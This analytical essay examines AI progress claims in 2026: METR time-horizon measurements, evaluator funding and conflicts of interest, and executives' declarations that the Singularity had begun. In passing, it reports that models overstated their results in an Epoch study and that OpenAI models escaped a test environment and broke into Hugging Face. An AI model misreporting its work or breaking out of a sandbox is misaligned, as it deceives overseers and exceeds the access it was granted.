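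Two thousand hours is roughly a working year. A firm deciding whether to hire graduates or sign a ten-year office lease would plan differently for 2028 than for 2030, and an AI company raising money would rather have investors use the first row. As with Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, an error in the starting figure matters less than the choice of row, since halving that figure to 13.5 hours would add only 3.6 months to the 22 in the first row.

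The horizon is also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour task is one that would take eight hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An employee familiar with the work would be faster. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but a horizon measured on tidy software tasks can't establish that.

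Long time horizons are difficult to measure. By May 2026, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) last replaced some of its tasks, in January 2026, the new ones extended the range it could measure, but its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. This made the same models appear to have improved about sevenfold a year instead of less than fivefold, although the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed.

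Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows why a single new data point should not change expectations too much. In January 2026 Cotra, who joined METR soon afterwards, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, though METR had measured it on different tasks.

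### Who pays METR

METR's funding rules are stricter than Epoch's. METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. The rule on employee donations used to be looser. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

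By contrast, Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work, as in larger, established industries. Payment could support many more evaluators than donations can. But bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies for ratings, and those agencies gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008.

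METR's rules still allow some ties to AI companies and their investors. Companies give it a significant amount of free access to their models, which would otherwise be a large expense, and they could make access harder for an evaluator they disliked. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn has also funded work on the dangers of AI for years, so his support may encourage alarming findings as much as findings that help Anthropic profit. Rules on donations also can't cover salaries that METR's researchers might later earn at AI companies. One author of the 2025 paper on time horizons had moved to Anthropic by the time it appeared.

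METR has criticised the companies despite these connections. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR more access that autumn.

### Results that disappointed the people paying

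In October 2026, Epoch published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with results that were unwelcome to two of its clients. The study tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

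METR's November tests also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by having a computer check millions of answers, but they can't do that for choosing a research direction, because a choice may take months to prove good or bad.

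The shortfall matters because Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires machines that are better than people at designing machines. A model might write nearly all of a company's code and still depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic has some evidence that this dependence is shrinking. In an internal test described by The Next Web, Claude's suggestion for the next step in a research session was at least as good as the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But the test covered single steps that a person had already identified as important, whereas Epoch's task required the models to choose their own steps toward a result.

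A result against the publisher's interest deserves more weight than one in its favour. In the invented example of the analyst who sells shares in an AI fund, the announcement of human-level AI within ten years raised a listener's estimate only from 50 to 54 percent. The opposite announcement should lower the estimate from 50 to 20 percent, the same as if the disinterested analyst had made it. The seller rarely says "not soon", but does so four times as often when AI is not near (20 percent of cases) as when it is (5 percent).

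Epoch's result deserves only some of this extra weight. OpenAI and Anthropic sponsored other work but not this test, and Epoch has a reputation for independence to maintain. A disappointing score can also help an AI company facing regulators who worry about machines improving themselves.

### Disclosure, replication, fixed measures and liability

Disclosing funding gives readers a reason to look more closely, but they may not discount the claims enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave even higher figures than those who had it but did not disclose it, and the people they advised corrected for only part of the exaggeration. Disclosure works better if it comes before anyone relies on the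 work. If Epoch had been free to name OpenAI in its first message to mathematicians, the mathematicians could have refused or asked for conditions.

Readers have to take less on trust when outsiders can replicate a result. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so other researchers could fit a logistic curve to its results or question its treatment of difficulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch checked Hoffmann's corrected scaling law by reconstructing data from one of the original paper's charts. They found that one of the original paper's three estimates was inconsistent with the other two and had implausibly narrow margins of error.

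Outside readers cannot check the evidence that Anthropic redacts. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants its evaluators to hold no equity in it and not to depend on it financially, and it now gives METR access similar to an employee's. This independence removes one source of bias, but independent evaluators can still make mistakes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the study of AI risks is too immature for outsiders to certify a company's claims by private judgement, and that safety standards can't develop unless the evidence is open. A partial remedy would be to give a second team the same confidential data and have it report before seeing the first team's findings.

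METR's policy is to publish a time horizon for any public AI model once it has an estimate it is confident in, whatever the result. This guards against selective publication, as when the consultancy published only the most exciting of its five models of driverless lorries. But METR lacks the capacity to test every AI model, so its choice of which to test could still affect the trend.

A company that commits to a measure in advance can't switch between code share, code volume and research leadership according to which is growing fastest. But a fixed test stops measuring progress once AI models can complete nearly all of it. Evaluators can replace a test without losing the trend if they run several models on both the old and new versions, publish both sets of results, and explain how much of any change comes from the new tasks. A company could likewise commit to reporting the same three or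 four figures every quarter, and to recalculating earlier figures whenever it changes a definition.

Statements to investors carry a legal risk that a blog post usually doesn't. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood or misleading omission in its registration statement, without proving that it meant to deceive them. A 1995 law that shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

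Anthropic can be held liable for false statements, so inventing a figure such as the 90 percent is riskier than choosing a flattering one. If Claude did write that share of the code, the statement is true even if the code contributed little to research. Lawyers also have reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because a company that has warned investors is harder to sue. The warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold could therefore reflect legal caution as well as a considered forecast.

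## Executives declare that the Singularity has begun, 2026

In 2026, leaders of five technology companies said publicly that the Singularity had begun or was close. All five companies gain if customers and investors expect AI to change the economy quickly. If these executives are right, the Singularity came within Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 and almost twenty years before Kurzweil's date.

### Five declarations in ten months

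Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, spoke first. In January he announced that people had "entered the Singularity" and called 2026 the year of the Singularity, according to Electrek (2026). That month he also said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and would be by 2027 at the latest, as The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) reports. On 31 January he called Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, "just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026).

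Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May, after more than two hours of product announcements, with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that Google had debated whether to end this way, and that to him the word means "the era that we're in". He cited as evidence AI agents and coding tools that were starting to work properly, and faster progress in science and mathematics. At Stanford University three days later, he predicted that people would realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills in 2026, according to a transcript published by McDowell (2026). The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) reports that he also called for more international coordination on regulating AI.

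Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 25 July, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He described it as the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about at lunch "in a very not-serious way" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in didn't prove Altman right, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down.

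Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, had been using the word since spring. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison recalls opening the company's conference the day before by proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity", which was 29 April, counting from 1 January. The claim became news on 19 August, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published their letter to investors. In the letter (Stripe, 2026), they call the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and write that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". They had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start new firms. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, later quoted them as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", which presents a decision about how to run a company as a statement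 of fact.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case in a lecture on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told the economists and officials that "the singularity is here" and that all science would speed up in the coming years. He published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

| Speaker | Audience | Meaning of "Singularity" | Evidence offered | Commercial position |
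|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January | Followers on X; Davos | None given | The rate of AI progress | Head of Tesla, whose sales were falling, and of SpaceX, five months before it sold shares to the public |
| Hassabis, May | Software developers; Stanford students | The present era, on the way to human-level AI | Useful agents, better coding tools, faster science | Head of Google's AI laboratory, speaking at a product launch |
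| Altman, July | Podcast listeners | None given | His sense that an old daydream had come true | Head of OpenAI, which had filed papers for a share listing in June |
| The Collisons, August | Stripe's investors | A large bend in long-run trends | New firms; Stripe's own growth | Founders of a private company that was announcing its largest acquisition |
| Clark, October | Economists, bankers and officials | AI speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep up | AI results in mathematics, biology, robotics and coding | Co-founder of Anthropic, a month before its shares began trading |

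### Weaker claims than Vinge's

In Vinge's definition of the Singularity, greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, and people's existing models of the world then stop working. Each of the five executives claimed less than this.

Clark comes closest, and he quoted Vinge on both parts. But his own definition requires only that AI make science and technology move so quickly that people struggle to keep up. Machines could do that by being fast, cheap and numerous, without being more intelligent than the best scientists. His examples fit this milder reading. They include AI contributions to famous problems such as the Jacobian conjecture, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. Anthropic had written in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that AI able to develop its own successor was "not there yet". Its chief executive,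 Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That phrase implies fast growth but no singularity.

Clark also relied on the kind of model that Vinge expected people to discard. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), describes the scenarios by Anthropic's economists that he presented in Bangkok. Without an extra boost from AI, American output would reach $33.5 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices. AI adds 1.6 percent to that figure in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32.4 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent a year, which would double the economy in under five years. But the modest boost is smaller than one ordinary year of growth, which the economists put at about 2 percent. An official who accepted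 that the Singularity had begun would still not know which scenario to plan for.

Musk's statements are inconsistent under Vinge's definition, in which superhuman intelligence has to come before the Singularity. In January he announced that people had entered the Singularity, but he also said that month that AI smarter than any human might still be up to two years away.

Altman had argued in a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", that the change would be gradual, with each new ability soon becoming routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that any new capability could then count as another sign that the Singularity has arrived. It is hard to think of anything that would count against the claim. Hassabis took less of a risk than the others, because "foothills" implies that the Singularity is still ahead and nobody can check his forecast before 2036.

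The Collisons' definition does not mention intelligence. Long-run trends also change direction for ordinary reasons. For example, applications to start a business in the United States rose by about half between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist well known for criticising claims about AI, complained that none of the executives had said what they meant. He tried several definitions, including technology that has escaped human control, people who have merged with computers, and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and concluded that the world had not reached any of them. His complaint is fair to Musk and Altman but less so to Clark, who gave a definition and evidence that bears on it. Even so, many listeners still understand "singularity" in its older, stronger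 sense, so evidence for a mild version can leave them believing more than the speaker has defended.

### What Stripe counted

The Collisons were the only executives to date the Singularity by economic measurements. They reported that Stripe's net revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41 percent higher than a year earlier. Stripe also told Kahn that sign-ups by new companies had risen 50 percent in a year, the biggest jump ever, and that incorporations through Atlas, a service that sets up companies in Delaware, had more than doubled. It said the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median business that joined in 2025 had earned at the same stage.

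Sign-ups and Atlas incorporations count Stripe's customers. They rise when people start more companies, but also when Stripe wins a larger share of the companies that people would have started anyway. According to the letter, Atlas handles over a quarter of all Delaware incorporations. Suppose Delaware registers 1,000 companies in a year, 250 of them through Atlas, and Atlas handled 125 the year before. This doubling would raise Delaware's total by at most 14 percent, from 875 to 1,000, if the number registered by other routes stayed at 750. It would not raise the total at all if the 125 extra founders would otherwise have hired a lawyer or used a rival service.

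There is independent evidence of a smaller boom. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of Census Bureau data that found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute credits AI agents that do work founders would once have hired staff to do. That is plausible, though people also set up one-person firms when they can't find a job.

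AI could also raise Stripe's numbers by changing which payment company people choose. The Collisons write that the features developers like about Stripe, such as easy setup, also suit AI coding agents. If a founder asks an agent to build a website and the agent picks Stripe by default, Stripe gains a customer even if AI played no part in the founder's decision to start a business.

The revenue figure has similar problems. AI start-ups often collect money through Stripe and spend much of it on models from developers that also use Stripe, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If a customer pays a start-up $100 and the start-up pays $60 of that to a model developer, Stripe can handle $160 in payments for a service worth $100. Stripe had also recently bought several companies, and the letter doesn't separate their revenue from the 41 percent. The Collisons say their customers grow fast partly because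 innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe.

Stripe was already growing quickly before the point when its founders say the Singularity began. Payments through Stripe grew by 38 percent in 2024 and, according to Stripe's announcement of its annual letter, by 34 percent in 2025, to $1.9 trillion. Payment volume and revenue are different quantities, so these rates can't show exactly how much the trend changed in 2026.

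FT Alphaville, a Financial Times blog, noted that AI's effects on national productivity and employment were barely visible and wondered whether Stripe was seeing an epidemic of "startups without customers". The median revenue of Stripe's new customers is some evidence against this. If most of the extra sign-ups were hobby projects that sold nothing, the median should have fallen, unless Stripe left out businesses with no sales. So something probably did change for small internet businesses in 2026, though a Singularity would require a much larger change.

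The declaration was also useful to the Collisons. They were telling shareholders about Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models. Axios reported a price of more than $8 billion, mostly in Stripe shares, which is easier to defend if AI is about to transform commerce. The Collisons also described staying private as "a growing advantage as we venture into the vicissitudes of the singularity", though some of their investors may have preferred a listing that would let them sell their shares.

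### Three share listings, one of them postponed

Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, went public in June and raised $75 billion, then a record. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion. The shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

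OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on 8 June but remains private. In an interview published on 12 September, Altman said that a listing now would be "ill-advised", delaying any listing until at least 2027, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

Clark spoke in Bangkok 33 days before Anthropic's shares started trading, and he had a lot of money at stake. 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，"最牛文科生"赌中奇点* (2026) reports that Forbes had estimated his fortune at $15.5 billion that September. But nobody can tell whether the lecture raised the share price, because we can't observe what the price would have been without it. Investors also had other reasons to pay a high price. Randall reports that the company's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July.

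Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale seven weeks after declaring the Singularity, which weakens the idea that he declared it to prepare for the sale. But he still needed investors. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 with revenue of about $25 billion. A private company in that position has as much reason to sound optimistic as a listed one.

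### Do warnings sell shares?

Critics argue that AI companies profit from frightening people as well as from exciting them. When a company warns that its product may be too powerful to control, it also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful. According to The Edge Singapore, critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are bad. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that within two weeks in June both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed to go public.

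Clark replied to the charge of marketing by saying that "we say this stuff because we think the world needs to know the truth". A stronger reply is that companies would not usually choose marketing that could hurt them. In June Amodei proposed letting the government block the release of unsafe AI, a power that it could use against Anthropic. On 12 September he called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models, and AI shares fell around the world the following Monday. Two months later, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI developers to stop work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cited company leaders' own warnings as evidence.

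Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would necessarily hold the September warnings against the companies. He told CNBC that they would have reason to do so only if the companies stopped buying computing power, training models and planning to go public. Anthropic had instead agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the eleven months to August. Luria's test is a good one, because actions that cost money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. OpenAI passed a small version of it in July. According to Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026), the company suspended access to a model after internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed, and later restored limited access under monitoring.

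The executives' defenders can also point out that several of them held these views before they had an AI company to promote. Clark was a reporter at Bloomberg until 2016, when he told a colleague he was leaving because "AI is more important than anything else", as quoted in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. He co-founded Anthropic about five years later. Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with a plan to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, which confused the few investors he could find. He later gave away the protein structures that his laboratory's AlphaFold program predicted, although he thought they would have been hugely valuable if Google had kept them.

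This history makes it unlikely that they came to believe in AI because of money. It is weaker evidence that money didn't influence their claim that the Singularity began in 2026, since by then they had fortunes or laboratories that depended on AI. And it doesn't apply to the Collisons, who had run a payments company for some fifteen years before they started using the word.

Marcus notes that Musk was talking about the singularity as early as 2017, so Musk did not invent the idea to support a share sale. But Electrek interprets his latest claims as an attempt to associate Tesla with the excitement about AI while its car sales fall. It also notes that he predicted human-level AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't arrive. His record of missed dates is a reason to discount his next prediction, whatever his motive.

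The simplest defence of the executives is that AI improved enormously in 2026. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems. On a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 49 correct answers at an average cost of under $3 each, and the experts who wrote the test changed several of their own answers after the models gave different ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reports these results, along with the experts' caution that AI agents had not yet turned success on assigned problems into new advances in physics.

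People outside the five companies changed their minds at about the same time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. His reversal came just before Musk's posts and the date the Collisons chose, which suggests that the executives were reacting to something real, even if "Singularity" overstates it.

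### Sellers who say the opposite

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has as much to gain from AI as any of the five. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, and Randall reports that in September it was discussing investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic's share offering. Yet in July Huang called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and suggested that some companies could benefit from regulation written in their favour. Rejecting predictions of extinction is different from denying rapid progress. His position also suits Nvidia, whose sales would suffer if governments slowed AI development.

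One can therefore find a commercial motive both for an executive who warns about AI and for one who dismisses the warnings. Because the explanation fits both statements equally well, it doesn't help a listener decide which to believe. For it to be useful, an analyst would have to predict from it which executives will warn and which will reassure, or identify someone whose message changed when their interests did.

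A month after declaring that the Singularity had begun, Altman admitted on another podcast that he had been "wrong about a few things". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected it to disrupt business very soon and leave the software industry "up for grabs right away". Instead, customers kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said. He also complained that people building AI had made it seem scary by talking about a 25 percent chance that it would destroy the world.

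The admission was against his interest, since OpenAI's investors would prefer faster adoption, though the complaint about scary talk was convenient for a company competing with Anthropic. The admission also conflicts more with the Collisons' view of the Singularity than with his own. If the Singularity is a bend in economic trends, as they see it, inertia on that scale is evidence that it has not begun, whereas a Singularity inside AI laboratories can begin while the economy barely moves.

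### Rapid progress without a Singularity

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan base a general position on this kind of inertia in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and less on what the models can do. An IMF staff note of April 2026, which EconoTimes cites, similarly ties AI's economic effects to how widely people adopt it.

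Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks where a computer can check the answer and how well it performs on open-ended ones. They therefore want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

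They can accept nearly all of Clark's evidence, since they would expect great progress in mathematics and coding, where machines can check the work. But they disagree with him about whether that progress will spread to the rest of science at a similar pace. Axios observed in August that people at the AI companies still chose the research goals and validated the results, which are open-ended tasks.

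Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is weakest where people can use AI without waiting for slow organisations to change. A founder who starts a one-person firm with AI agents has no departments to reorganise or staff to retrain. The 20 percent rise in such firms is a small sign that this is happening. But these firms still have to sell to customers who, as Altman found, keep buying from companies they already know. If AI-run newcomers begin to take large amounts of business from established companies within a year or two, human institutions will no longer set the pace as the three expect.
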